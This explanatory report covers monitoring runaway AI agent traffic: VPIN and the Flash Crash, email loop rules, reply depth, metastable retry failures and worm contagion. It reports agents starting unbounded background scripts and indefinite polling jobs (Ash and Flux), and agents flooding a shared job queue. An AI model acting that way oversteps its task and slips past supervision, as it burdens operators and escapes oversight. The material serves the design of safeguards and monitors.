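In 2011, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading, or VPIN, an indicator based on how one-sided trading is. Very one-sided trading may mean that some traders know something intermediaries don't. The intermediaries then tend to lose money and may withdraw, which leaves the market short of depth.

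VPIN divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time. In the main version for the E-mini, a bucket is 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's trading. The indicator is the average imbalance over the last 50 buckets:

$$\text{VPIN} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\frac{|B_k - S_k|}{V}$$

Here V is the size of a bucket, and B_k and S_k are the buy and sell volumes in bucket k. A bucket with 24,000 contracts of buying and 16,000 of selling has an imbalance of 0.2. Buckets fill faster when trading is heavy, so the indicator updates more often when a supervisor needs it.

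Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so whether it counts toward B or S depends on who initiated it, which the data used for VPIN don't record. The original method therefore classified all of each minute's volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. VPIN's inventors calculated that it reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m. on May 6, two minutes before the crash began. They also found that it moved before the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices.

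Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, repeated the calculation with E-mini data from January 2008 onward. They confirmed that VPIN had climbed all day, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had exceeded 0.53 on 26 (4.3 percent) of the earlier days, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off about once a month without a crash. VPIN reached its record high only after the crash had subsided. With a newer method of classifying trades, which VPIN's inventors adopted in 2012, VPIN had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

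Andersen and Bondarenko's deeper objection was that heavy trading raises VPIN automatically. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each minute counts as buying or selling, so the labels carry no information. In a quiet market with 1,000 contracts a minute, a 40,000-contract bucket takes 40 minutes to fill, the coin tosses mostly cancel, and the average imbalance is about 0.13. In a busy market with 10,000 contracts a minute, the same bucket fills in four minutes, and the average imbalance is 0.375. VPIN has roughly tripled only because trading sped up. When they replaced the one-minute intervals with blocks of equal volume, VPIN's relationship with volatility changed from positive to negative.

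The inventors replied in a rejoinder, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), that independent research and some of the critics' own results refute the claim that VPIN doesn't work. The critics had indeed confirmed that the highest VPIN in their sample occurred on the day of the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko answered in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) that VPIN did not improve predictions of future volatility once they controlled for current volume and volatility. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (2015), they compared the newer classification method with more accurate data on who had initiated each trade. They concluded that VPIN predicts volatility only because rising volatility causes the method to misclassify trades systematically.

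The critics' test is more relevant to a supervisor, who can already see volume and volatility. A complicated indicator for agent traffic should have to pass the same test. If a measure of "conversation imbalance" rises before incidents, its designer should check whether message counts alone would have given the same warning.

### Identities, clocks and the audit trail

Outsiders could not have calculated the 27,000 and the 200, because the E-mini's public feed shows price and volume but doesn't identify traders. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that listed each trade's buyer and seller accounts, price, quantity and time to the nearest second, with a sequence number to order trades within the same second. The records were complete because the E-mini trades in only one place.

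The stock market was much harder to reconstruct. Levin counted 13 exchanges, 36 private trading networks known as dark pools, and more than 200 brokers that executed clients' trades internally. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described the collection of trading data as neither standardized nor fully automated. Even for futures, the CFTC normally received completed trades but not the order book. Its special request for one day of data on the main E-mini contract produced more than 14 million messages.

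Comparing records from several venues also requires synchronized clocks. Suppose a trader sees a price fall at one exchange and sells at another 5 milliseconds later. If the second exchange's clock is 20 milliseconds slow, the sale appears to come before the price fall that prompted it. Sequence numbers don't help, because each venue numbers its events separately.

In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that records each order in US stocks and listed options from creation through every change to cancellation or execution. Brokers attach an identifier for the customer and generally have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. That tolerance is too wide to put the fastest traders' actions in order. Brokers can also report as late as 8 a.m. on the next trading day, so the database can help investigate a crash but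 can't stop one. It doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 crash began.

Monitoring AI agents requires less precise clocks than monitoring high-frequency traders, because an agent usually takes seconds to write a reply. Identifying who is behind the activity is harder, since one person may run many agents and one agent may use several accounts. Pooling logs across companies is also difficult.

### Carrying the measures over to agents

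Most of the measures have a rough counterpart in agent traffic.

| Market measure | Counterpart among agents | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Message rate | Messages or calls per agent per minute | One message may contain several requests or none |
| Order-to-trade ratio | Revisions per shipped order, or offers per signed deal | Much work has no definite moment of completion |
| Cancellations | Withdrawn requests and undone edits | An agent may abandon a request without telling anyone |
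| Data-feed delay | Age of unread messages and of the data an agent uses | An agent may be waiting for a person's approval, as it should |
| Self-trading | Exchanges between agents with the same owner | One company's agents are supposed to work together |
| Order-book depth | Unused quota, idle agents and available human reviewers | An idle agent may lack the skill or permission for the task |
| VPIN | Imbalance between requests and answers per 1,000 messages | A message has no buying or selling side |

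An order has a standard form, with fields for the instrument, quantity and price, and a venue can recognize a cancellation from its message type. Even so, the European regulation needs a table to specify how to count more than two dozen order types, plus a rule for types not in the table. A pegged order, which follows the market price automatically, counts once even if the venue updates it thousands of times, because the trader sent only one instruction.

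Agents that write in ordinary language have no such table. "Let's hold off on the gloves for now" might be a cancellation, a postponement or a remark that changes nothing. An operator could have another AI model label each message, but it would make errors, perhaps more of them when traffic is heavy and messages are short. An indicator built on those labels could then rise with volume, as VPIN did, for a similar reason. The market measures are easier to adapt to procurement and API calls, where software already requires fixed fields, than to email or negotiation.

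## Message loops between autoresponders and between agents

Email had runaway programs long before AI agents, and its engineers learned to stop most of them without measuring traffic. Their main concern was the message loop, in which each message causes a program to send another and nothing in the programs stops the exchange. Like the glove agents' revisions, the traffic in a loop continues without growing.

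A message loop is an exchange that contains nothing that will end it, so length alone doesn't distinguish a loop from a long conversation. Two purchasing agents might need 60 messages to agree on a contract with 30 clauses, but they finish once they have agreed on every clause. Two agents that thank each other for every message are already in a loop at the third message, when a count of messages would still look normal.

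*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard, uses the term "sorcerer's apprentice mode" for a bug in which a program answers one message with several, each of which triggers the same bug, so the traffic grows. Suppose three agents on a mailing list always reply to everyone. Each message reaches two other agents and both answer it, so the number of messages doubles every round. Starting from one message, the tenth round of replies contains 1,024 messages.

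### The ARMM incident

A single program can loop by answering itself. In 1993, Richard Depew was testing ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation), a program to cancel anonymous posts on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. A bug made ARMM treat its own control messages as anonymous posts. The entry *ARMM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, puts the number of messages at more than 200 on the night of March 30. Templeton, in *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, gives the date as March 31 and adds that the messages went to the group for discussing how to run Usenet. The flood crashed at least one mail system, and Depew soon apologized.

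Each message added text to the subject, the identifier and some other headers of the message before it, until the headers filled several screens. Headers that long suggest a single chain of messages. If every message had instead triggered two more, seven rounds would have produced more than 200 messages, with at most seven additions to any header. Because the headers kept growing, no two messages were identical, and a filter that discarded exact copies would have let them all through.

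### How email stops a loop

An email has a visible sender address and a separate return address, which mail servers use for failure notices. Under Moore's recommendations, a vacation responder that receives a message should work through these steps:

1. Look for a header called Auto-Submitted. If its value is anything other than "no", don't reply. Programs use "auto-replied" for answers and "auto-generated" for messages they send unprompted, such as scheduled reports.
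2. Look at the return address. If it is empty, don't reply.
3. Check whether this sender has already received the same notice recently. If so, don't reply. The recommended period is seven days.
4. Otherwise, send one notice to the return address. Label it "auto-replied" and leave its own return address empty.

Replying to a single address also keeps one message from triggering several.

Suppose Ana writes to Ben, who is on vacation, and then leaves on vacation herself. Each has an autoresponder that takes ten seconds to answer.

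| Rules that the responders follow | Total messages, including Ana's |
|---|---|
| None | 8,640 a day until somebody intervenes |
| Both follow all the rules | 2 |
| Neither marks its notices, but both remember whom they have answered | 3 |
| Only Ana's responder follows the rules | 3 or 4 |

If both responders follow all the rules, Ben's notice arrives with a label and an empty return address, and Ana's responder ignores it. If only Ana's responder follows them, Ben's notice has no label, so Ana's responder answers it once, leaving the return address empty. Ben's responder then either has nowhere to reply or writes to the visible address. If it writes, Ana's responder has already answered Ben and doesn't reply again. One program that follows the rules is therefore enough to end the loop, which is useful when the other belongs to a stranger.

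*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the specification for passing mail between servers, covers loops that involve no replies. If Ana forwards all her mail to Ben and Ben forwards all his to her, a single message circulates between them. Each server that handles the message adds a line beginning with "Received", so a server can count these lines and reject the message if they exceed a limit. Klensin recommends a limit of at least 100 and calls the method "effective, although rarely optimal". According to Microsoft's *Setting the Message Hop Count*, when a message exceeded the limit on an older Windows mail server, the server returned it to the sender with a failure notice. Failure notices have an empty return address, and a server must not send one in response to another, so the notice can't start a new loop.

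The hop limit would not stop Ana's and Ben's vacation responders, because every reply is a new message with new Received lines. On a mailing list, an administrator raised a similar problem with returned mail. Suter (2005), in *Detect mail loops in mimedefang?*, replied that an undetectable loop was possible in theory but that the hop limit was enough in practice. The hop limit may have been enough for mail servers, but partly because responders followed the other rules.

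The email rules use a label for automation, a record of past replies and a counter. None of these requires a baseline or an estimate of n. But the label is voluntary, and the record fails if the sender's address keeps changing, as it might with a help desk that creates a new address for every ticket.

### Ash and Flux

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers test them for two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, software tools and a scheduler. One agent kept answering messages it had already answered because it had been instructed to check email and respond when appropriate. The team eventually restricted it to unread messages, which gave it the kind of memory that email autoresponders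 already had.

The team's study of loops began with a false alarm. The owner of two agents, Ash and Flux, saw them replying to each other repeatedly, panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried to create a real loop in four ways.

- They asked Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, checking less and less often, and stopped.
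- They asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file, so that each check would change what it was checking. Ash started two background scripts, neither with an end condition, and announced that the setup was complete.
- They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. After about six minutes, it sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.
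- They told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents talked for about an hour, designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and then stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going. Flux had also created a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

Even researchers who have the logs can get the duration of a loop badly wrong. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) had described the same relay as lasting at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens and ending when the owner intervened. That averages fewer than 300 tokens an hour. If the agents used them all in one hour, the rate was over 200 times higher.

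The relay is weak evidence that agents fall into loops on their own, because the instruction required a reply to every message and the agents still stopped. The researchers wanted to show that such failures are possible and did not estimate how often they occur. The background scripts are more worrying because they came from an ordinary-looking request and sent no messages, so a supervisor watching the chat would have missed them.

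Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for paths along which an agent could keep calling models or tools with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, or 0.7 percent of those searched. In one project, the program called the model again whenever the model requested another web search, and each round made the message history longer. The true share of projects with loops could be higher, because the method excludes agents that loop without a visible fault in the code.

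The major agent frameworks offer turn limits, but Hou and colleagues found that developers may omit them or put them in the wrong place. For example, two agents that are each limited to ten steps per incoming message can still write to each other forever, because every new message restarts the count.

### Why the email rules don't transfer directly

A vacation responder sends the same text every time, so a program can recognize the repetition by comparing messages. An AI agent's replies vary because language models choose their words partly at random and each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one. Two agents might write "Thanks for confirming", "Glad we're aligned" and "Great, I'll consider this settled" without ever repeating a sentence. The seven-day rule prohibits sending the same response twice, so an agent that rephrases could follow the rule literally and still loop all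 week. A stricter rule of one reply per sender per week would end the loop, but it would also prevent the agent from doing nearly everything else it does.

Exact comparison still works for structured actions. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call that an agent has already made with the same arguments and the same result. This test would probably flag the glove agents within minutes, because "set the quantity to 120" looks the same every time.

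A blanket ban on answering automated messages would also stop useful work. If a hospital's agent asks a supplier's agent for a delivery date, both the question and the answer are automated. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes similar exchanges between coding agents, such as one agent telling another that it has finished changing a database and that it is now safe to build on the result. Moore anticipated such uses in his 2004 standard, which lists email services that accept requests from other programs. The standard requires a responder that invites replies from another responder to prevent loops, so the responder's designer needs a way to tell when an automated exchange has gone on too long.

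### Reply depth

Reply depth is a message's position in a chain of replies. The first message has depth 0, and each reply is one level deeper than the message it answers. Hop count, by contrast, is the number of servers that have handled a single message. Software can often calculate reply depth from email headers that identify earlier messages in the thread, and Moore recommends including these headers in automatic replies.

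The right limit depends on how long normal conversations last. Suppose each message in ordinary agent traffic gets one reply with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets none. Then 33 percent of conversations reach depth 5, about 1 percent reach depth 20, and roughly one in five billion reaches depth 100, while a loop reaches all three depths. A limit of 5 would interrupt a third of normal conversations, but a limit of 20 would interrupt few and still stop Ana's and Ben's responders in about three minutes. Real conversations are less regular than this, and negotiations may need a higher limit.

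Measuring depth also catches slow loops, though it takes longer. The glove agents would reach a depth of 20 in ten minutes at one revision every 30 seconds, and in almost a week at one every eight hours.

However, depth measures only the length of a chain. If every message triggers three replies, a conversation that stops at depth 5 can contain 364 messages. An agent can also escape the count by starting a new thread, or by writing in response to a scheduled job like the one Flux created.

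### Speed, meaning and human input

A limit on reply speed is simpler. By default, OpenClaw allows two bots to exchange 20 messages in 60 seconds and then ignores the pair for a minute, according to its *Bot loop protection*. This can stop very fast faults, such as some retries by software clients. But it would not stop Ana's and Ben's responders, which send only six messages a minute, and a pair that stayed at the limit could exchange 28,800 messages a day. OpenClaw previously described the feature as preventing bots from replying to each other indefinitely, but now acknowledges that slower exchanges can continue.

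Testing for repeated meaning should catch agents that repeat themselves in different words. The usual method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how similar two lists are. George, Ray and colleagues tried this in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) on 1,575 runs of an AI application that answers questions about stocks. They had labeled 57 of the runs as containing bad cycles, in which an agent repeated work without making progress.

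| Method | Bad cycles found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of steps | 88% | 30% |
| Similar meaning | 91% | 16% |
| Repeated steps, then similar meaning | 86% | 62% |

Similarity alone produced 267 false alarms, mainly because tables of share prices for different companies looked alike. The combined method was much better, but its figures come from the settings that worked best on the same data, so they may overstate how well it would work in other applications. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, also begins with a rule that takes little compute and checks for repeated actions, then has a language model confirm that the agent is stuck.

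A similarity check would probably not have flagged the relay between Ash and Flux, because their conversation moved on to a new project. They were producing new text that nobody had asked for, and judging whether that text was progress requires knowing what the owner wanted.

Showing the owner how many messages had passed since a person last wrote would have prevented the false alarm, because the count would have kept returning to zero. On its own, though, the count is a poor alarm, since agents that work overnight are supposed to manage without people. A person's presence doesn't prove safety either, because an outsider can keep somebody else's agents busy at the owner's expense. The count also depends on knowing which messages people wrote, and reliable agent identifiers would help with that. On the messaging service Telegram, for instance, bots that post in a channel's name don't carry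 a bot label, and OpenClaw's speed limit doesn't apply to them.

Counting reply depth from the last human message combines two of these tests and is probably the best first alarm. It works at any speed without analyzing the text, and the count would have stayed low during the false alarm. When the count gets too high, an operator can use the more demanding test of meaning, or pause the exchange and ask the owner whether it should continue.

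### Labels and limits in current agent software

Some agent software already has safeguards against message loops like those in email. When one OpenClaw agent writes to another through OpenClaw's messaging tool, the message carries a label showing that it did not come from a user. By default, the two agents can alternate for up to five turns, and operators can set this limit anywhere from 0 to 20. When a group of agents responds to one message, OpenClaw allows at most 4 rounds and 32 turns in total. A group that branches widely will reach the turn limit before the round limit, so the turn limit stops growth that a limit on depth alone would miss.

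Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, labels messages from other sessions in a similar way. It also refuses rapid bursts of messages and messages that a session sends to itself. ARMM's error was sending messages to itself. An agent waiting for another to finish can request a single notice instead of checking repeatedly. That request expires after 12 hours, whereas Flux's message-checking job had no expiry.

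The receiving agent in OpenClaw can also end an exchange early with a special reply, which is useful but does not replace an enforced limit. During a confrontation with one of the researchers, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever somebody new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no way to mute incoming messages.

OpenClaw keeps its count for groups in the memory of one installation and loses it after a restart. If agents at two companies email each other, neither company's internal counter covers the whole exchange. Each message would have to carry the label and the depth, as emails do with the Auto-Submitted and Received headers, and both companies' software would have to act on them.

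## Retries that keep a system overloaded after the cause is gone

An agent that gets no answer to a request will usually send it again. This helps if the network lost the request. But if the service is slow because it has too much to do, each retry adds to its work, and the service can stay overloaded long after the original problem has ended. Engineers call this lasting overload a metastable failure.

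Ordinary overload ends when demand falls or capacity returns. When the 300 travelers' agents described earlier contact a rebooking service in the same minute, some wait longer than others, but the queue then clears. In a metastable failure, the queue keeps growing even after demand and capacity have returned to normal.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) builds on a framework that Bronson and colleagues drew from failures at Facebook. The framework separates the trigger, the event that starts an overload, from the sustaining effect, the feedback that keeps the overload going after the trigger is gone. During the failure, the machines are busy but goodput, the rate of useful completed work, is very low.

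### How 1,000 requests a second becomes too few

In the slides for their talk, Huang and colleagues give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other software interferes and cuts its capacity to 600, so clients start to retry, which raises the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, which is no longer enough to handle the load.

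Timeouts help explain why a service with room for 1,000 requests can't handle 700 real ones. Suppose clients wait three seconds, retry once and then give up, and the service takes requests in order of arrival. During the interference, the queue grows by 100 requests a second. After 18 seconds it holds 1,800, which is three seconds of work at the reduced capacity, so later requests won't be answered in time.

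If the interference stops after 15 seconds, the queue of 1,500 requests clears in five seconds and no client retries. If it lasts 30 seconds, the first retries arrive at about second 21, and the queue then grows by 800 requests a second, reaching about 9,300 when full capacity returns. A new request now waits more than nine seconds, but its client gives up after three, sends a copy, and gives up on the copy too. The service is running at full speed but processing requests whose clients have stopped waiting, and the queue still grows by 400 requests a second.

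The branching ratio would not reveal this failure. Of the 1,400 attempts each second, 700 are responses to an earlier attempt, so n is 0.5, which normally indicates a stable system. The feedback runs through the queue instead of from message to message. Each retry delays many unrelated requests, and some of those then time out too.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. A client sent insertions at a constant rate, waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then restricted the main server's processor for a few seconds.

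| Cut in processing power | Duration | Successful requests per second beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

The run that failed had one more second of interference than the run that slowed only briefly. In the failed run, attempts peaked at around 20,000 a second while goodput fell to 600 a second, or about 33 attempts per completed result. The researchers kept the workload running for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery.

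### Three attempts at each of five layers

Retries multiply when services depend on each other. Suppose a manager's assistant agent asks a purchasing agent for a delivery date. The purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent, which calls an inventory service, which uses a small program to query a database. Each of these five layers makes up to three attempts before it reports a failure to the layer above. If the database answers nobody, one question from the manager can produce

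$$3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 3^5 = 243$$

queries to the database.

This multiplication is hard to notice in normal conditions. If 1 percent of queries fail at random, the lowest layer's retries fix nearly all of them, the higher layers rarely see an error, and traffic rises by about 1 percent. The factor of 243 appears only when the database is failing completely, so an operator can't discover it by watching normal traffic. If only the lowest layer retried, the worst case would be three queries instead of 243.

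AI agents may add layers of retries that don't appear in any configuration file. After the software has used up its own retries and returned an error, the model can try again, perhaps with a reworded request or a different tool.

### What the survey of outages found

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for metastable failures. They report 22 failures at 11 organizations, 21 from the search and one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the 21, with 11 cases identified in the paper's text and a twelfth in its table. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted over three days. At Amazon's cloud business, AWS, metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade.

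The survey can't establish how common these failures are. Companies publish reports mainly about severe outages, and many leave out the details needed to recognize a sustaining effect. The researchers relied on their own judgment and marked several cases as only plausible. But the survey shows that these failures occur at companies with experienced engineers and good monitoring.

About 45 percent of the triggers involved unnoticed bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations. Engineers tend to treat such a trigger as the root cause and undo the change first. In a metastable failure, that prevents a recurrence but doesn't end the outage, because the retries no longer depend on the change.

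Some overloads involved feedback other than retries. In one failure at Spotify, the software also wrote extra log entries for requests that had timed out, so each timeout created work beyond the retry. At Twitter, a load test lengthened a queue, and the waiting jobs filled the computer's memory. Clearing memory then took processing time away from the jobs, which lengthened the queue further.

### Finding a vulnerable system before it fails

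Huang and colleagues call a system vulnerable if it works normally but a large enough trigger could leave it stuck. They calculate the safe load by dividing normal capacity by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the work or reduce the capacity. With one retry per request, the service in the example is safe below 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 requests a second, so its normal load of 700 makes it vulnerable. With two retries the limit is 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe.

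The safe level is simple to calculate, but staying below it means leaving capacity unused. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, which stores recent answers, deals with 90 percent of them, so operators naturally use the cache. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle, queries time out, and their answers never refill the cache. One database cluster in the survey normally ran at 10 to 30 percent of capacity and recovered by itself from a large trigger.

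*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) presents a more precise way to look for vulnerable settings. An engineer describes a service's queues, timeouts and retries in a few lines of code, and a mathematical model calculates in seconds whether the service will tend to recover or get stuck from each possible state. Simulations taking minutes then check the suspicious settings, followed by hours of tests of an imitation of the service on real cloud machines and, finally, a stress test of the service itself.

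Their example is a service that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer before retrying, up to five times. According to the model, the tipping point is at about 40 queued requests with at least 30 more waiting to be retried. The researchers simulated a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second. The service was still overloaded half an hour after the surge when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue had room for only 35. This is probably because a full queue of 150 means a wait of 15 seconds, three times the timeout, while a full queue of 35 means a wait of 3.5 seconds, so every request that enters it can be answered in time.

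The fast model becomes less accurate as retries multiply. Tests on cloud machines also produced a 20 percent higher share of retries than the simulation, and the researchers were still investigating why. They simulated at most three connected services, and they acknowledge that the predictions have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general definition. It represents a system as a set of queues through which units of work flow. A state is metastable if the system can reach it and if, for some continuing input, the system's output would keep differing forever from that of a system that started empty. In one example, a server handles three requests per round, and clients resend up to three per round when more than four are waiting. The server can clear a burst of eight requests,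 but after a burst of ten, clients resend as many requests each round as the server handles, so the queue never empties even if no new requests arrive. In this example n is 1, as it is for the glove agents.

They proved that a metastable state requires a feedback loop, but that a loop alone is not enough, because a plain queue with no retries has a loop and no metastable states. They also give a procedure that finds every metastable state in a system described this way. It compares a copy of the system that starts empty with a copy that starts in the state being examined, and checks whether any input can keep their outputs different. But the number of states grows with the product of the queue sizes. Three queues with room for 1,000 requests each have about a billion combinations, so checking a large system this way looks impractical.

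*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) tries to explain where these failures originate. It distinguishes a fault in a system's design from the failure that occurs when a shock exposes it. The fault is a combination of components whose individual responses to trouble are reasonable but cause trouble for each other. The paper describes an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. Alarms that check only for long delays and low goodput could miss a failure like that.

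The glove agents oscillate too, but this isn't a metastable failure. No quantity is both at least 120 and at most 100, so they have no healthy state to return to.

Because metastable faults are hard to find in advance, the June paper recommends proving that a system will recover from every shock of a specified kind. It also suggests handling new requests before retries. In its example, a server can process 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones. If it handles the new ones first, they all get through, and the remaining capacity gradually clears the backlog.

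Engineers can therefore find some vulnerable settings before a failure, at least in services simple enough to model. Networks of AI agents are likely to be harder to model. The Amazon method depends on knowing how long each request takes and when clients retry, and an agent that decides for itself whether to try again has no fixed retry policy. An operator would have to measure how the agent behaves when requests fail, and might need to measure it again after changing the model or the prompt.

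### Goodput, retry share, age and recovery time

Raw volume is a poor indicator of a metastable failure. The next table compares the worked example with a busy but healthy period at the same service.

| | Normal | Busy but healthy | Stuck after 30 seconds of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests per second | 700 | 950 | 700 |
| Attempts per second | 700 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Requests the service finishes per second | 700 | 950 | 1,000 |
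| Goodput (answers in time per second) | 700 | 950 | 0 |
| Attempts per completed result | 1 | 1 | No results |
| Retries as a share of attempts | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Wait in the queue | Under a second | Under a second | Over 9 seconds and rising |

The stuck service finishes more requests per second than on a normal day. A graph of finished requests would therefore look healthy unless it counted only the answers that arrived while the client was still waiting. Volume can also be low during a failure. In the Twitter case, engineers cut the load to more than 20 percent below its level before the peak, but the queue was still over 50 percent longer than before and the success rate was still falling. The load shedding eventually stopped the fall, but the success rate stayed below its target until they restarted the service.

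The number of requests per completed result compares attempted work with goodput, much as the order-to-trade ratio compares orders with trades. It stays near 1 during a healthy surge of any size, but it rose to 33 in the MongoDB test. As with handoffs per finished task, someone has to decide what counts as a result.

The retry share shows whether extra traffic consists of repeated requests or new demand. A service can calculate it only if clients mark their retries or reuse the original request's identifier. If an agent rewords a failed request and sends it under a new identifier, the service will count it as new demand and the retry share will be too low.

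Measuring the age of the oldest queued request requires no such labels and gives an earlier warning. In the worked example, the age exceeds one second about seven seconds into the interference, 14 seconds before the first retry. An operator can compare it with the clients' timeout, because almost all the work becomes useless once requests wait longer than that timeout.

Recovery time after small shocks measures how much spare capacity remains. A backlog of 1,500 requests at this service clears in 5 seconds when the load is 700, in 15 seconds when it is 900, and in 75 seconds when it is 980. If routine interruptions take longer and longer to clear, the system is becoming more vulnerable, even if it recovers every time. But a quick recovery from a small shock doesn't show how the system would respond to a slightly larger one. For example, MongoDB recovered from nine seconds of interference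 but failed after ten.

### Delaying, limiting and refusing work

Backoff means waiting longer before each retry, for example one second, then two, then four. Adding a random delay keeps clients from returning together. If 500 agents fail at the same moment and all wait exactly four seconds, the service receives all 500 requests at once again. If each agent instead picks a random delay of up to four seconds, about 125 requests arrive per second.

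In the June 2026 model, where clients retry indefinitely, exponential backoff (doubling the delay after each failed attempt) eliminated the failure. It's less effective when each client retries only once and new clients keep arriving. If 700 new requests arrive each second and all fail, delaying each retry by a minute postpones the combined load of 1,400 requests a second by a minute. The queue may clear in that minute if the trigger is already gone, but it won't during a long interruption.

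A retry budget instead limits total retries. If clients limit retries to 10 percent of their new requests, the load in the worked example can't exceed 770, and a service restored to 1,000 will work through its backlog. Across five layers, the worst case falls from 243 queries per request to about 1.6. But some requests will fail when one more attempt would have succeeded.

Once a failure has started, operators usually need load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the service can finish others. Engineers used it directly in over half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. Deciding how much to refuse is difficult. In the worked example, the safe load is 500 requests per second, so the service would have to refuse at least 200 of the 700 new requests each second. The refused clients must not simply retry, and refusing a request must take the service much less work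 than answering it. Engineers who don't know the safe load tend to refuse too few requests, and several of the outages ended only after engineers restarted servers.

### The job queue and the ledger

AI agents have produced similar amounts of wasted work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. One run had 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each accepted job.

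Those figures come from a single run, which Anthropic may have chosen because it was extreme. The system may also have been unable to accept more than 117 jobs. If so, goodput was already at its maximum, and only the number of requests per accepted job would have shown how much effort the agents were wasting.

The other case is the accounting agent described earlier, which made over 15,000 calls in under an hour because of one corrupted value. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published with Google Cloud, is the original source. Churchill emphasizes that no attacker was involved and that the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases.

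Only the job queue looks like feedback between agents. Each agent's polling makes it harder for the others to get a job accepted, which gives them a reason to poll more. They affect each other through the shared queue without exchanging messages, so counting replies would not detect the feedback. The evidence is incomplete, because agents built on the same model might each have polled 30 times a second even with the queue to themselves. Running one agent alone would show whether it still polls that often.

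Each failed attempt by the accounting agent prompted its next one, and no other agent had to respond. The corrupted value was still there, and correcting it might well have ended the loop, so this was not a metastable failure.

The two cases therefore need different remedies. Churchill proposes a ceiling that the software checks before every paid call, so that an agent like this one stops at, say, its two-hundredth call and a person takes over. In the job queue, stopping one agent would leave the rest competing. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, though it warns that success would depend on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. The queue's operator could also remove the reason to poll by giving each agent a place in line and notifying it when its turn comes.

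## Behavior that spreads from machine to machine

In the job queue, each agent may have had its own reason to poll. In contagion, an agent adopts a behavior because of another agent's message and then passes it on. Suppose a supplier's agent writes to a hospital's purchasing agent, "Mark your requests urgent to get a faster reply, and tell the other agents you deal with." If the purchasing agent starts marking its requests urgent and repeats the tip to five other agents, the habit is contagious. If 10,000 agents followed the tip but none repeated it, the message would be a broadcast and the habit would spread no further.

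A loop circulates among the same agents, as the glove agents' revisions do, while contagion keeps reaching new ones until none are left. Contagion leaves a chain of senders and recipients that a log can show. Herding, in which agents copy each other's visible choices, doesn't require them to exchange messages. For example, an agent might pick a supplier because a website shows that 900 others did, without having received a message from any of them.

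The best record of contagion between machines comes from internet worms, which are programs that exploit security flaws to copy themselves from computer to computer without any action by a user.

### How fast worms grew

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe a worm's growth with a standard equation from epidemiology:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\,(1 - i)$$

Here i is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and β is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time while almost all the others are still clean. At first, 1 − i is close to 1, so growth is exponential:

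$$i(t) \approx i(0)\,e^{\beta t}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta} \approx \frac{0.69}{\beta}$$

Growth slows later because more and more attempts reach machines that already have the worm.

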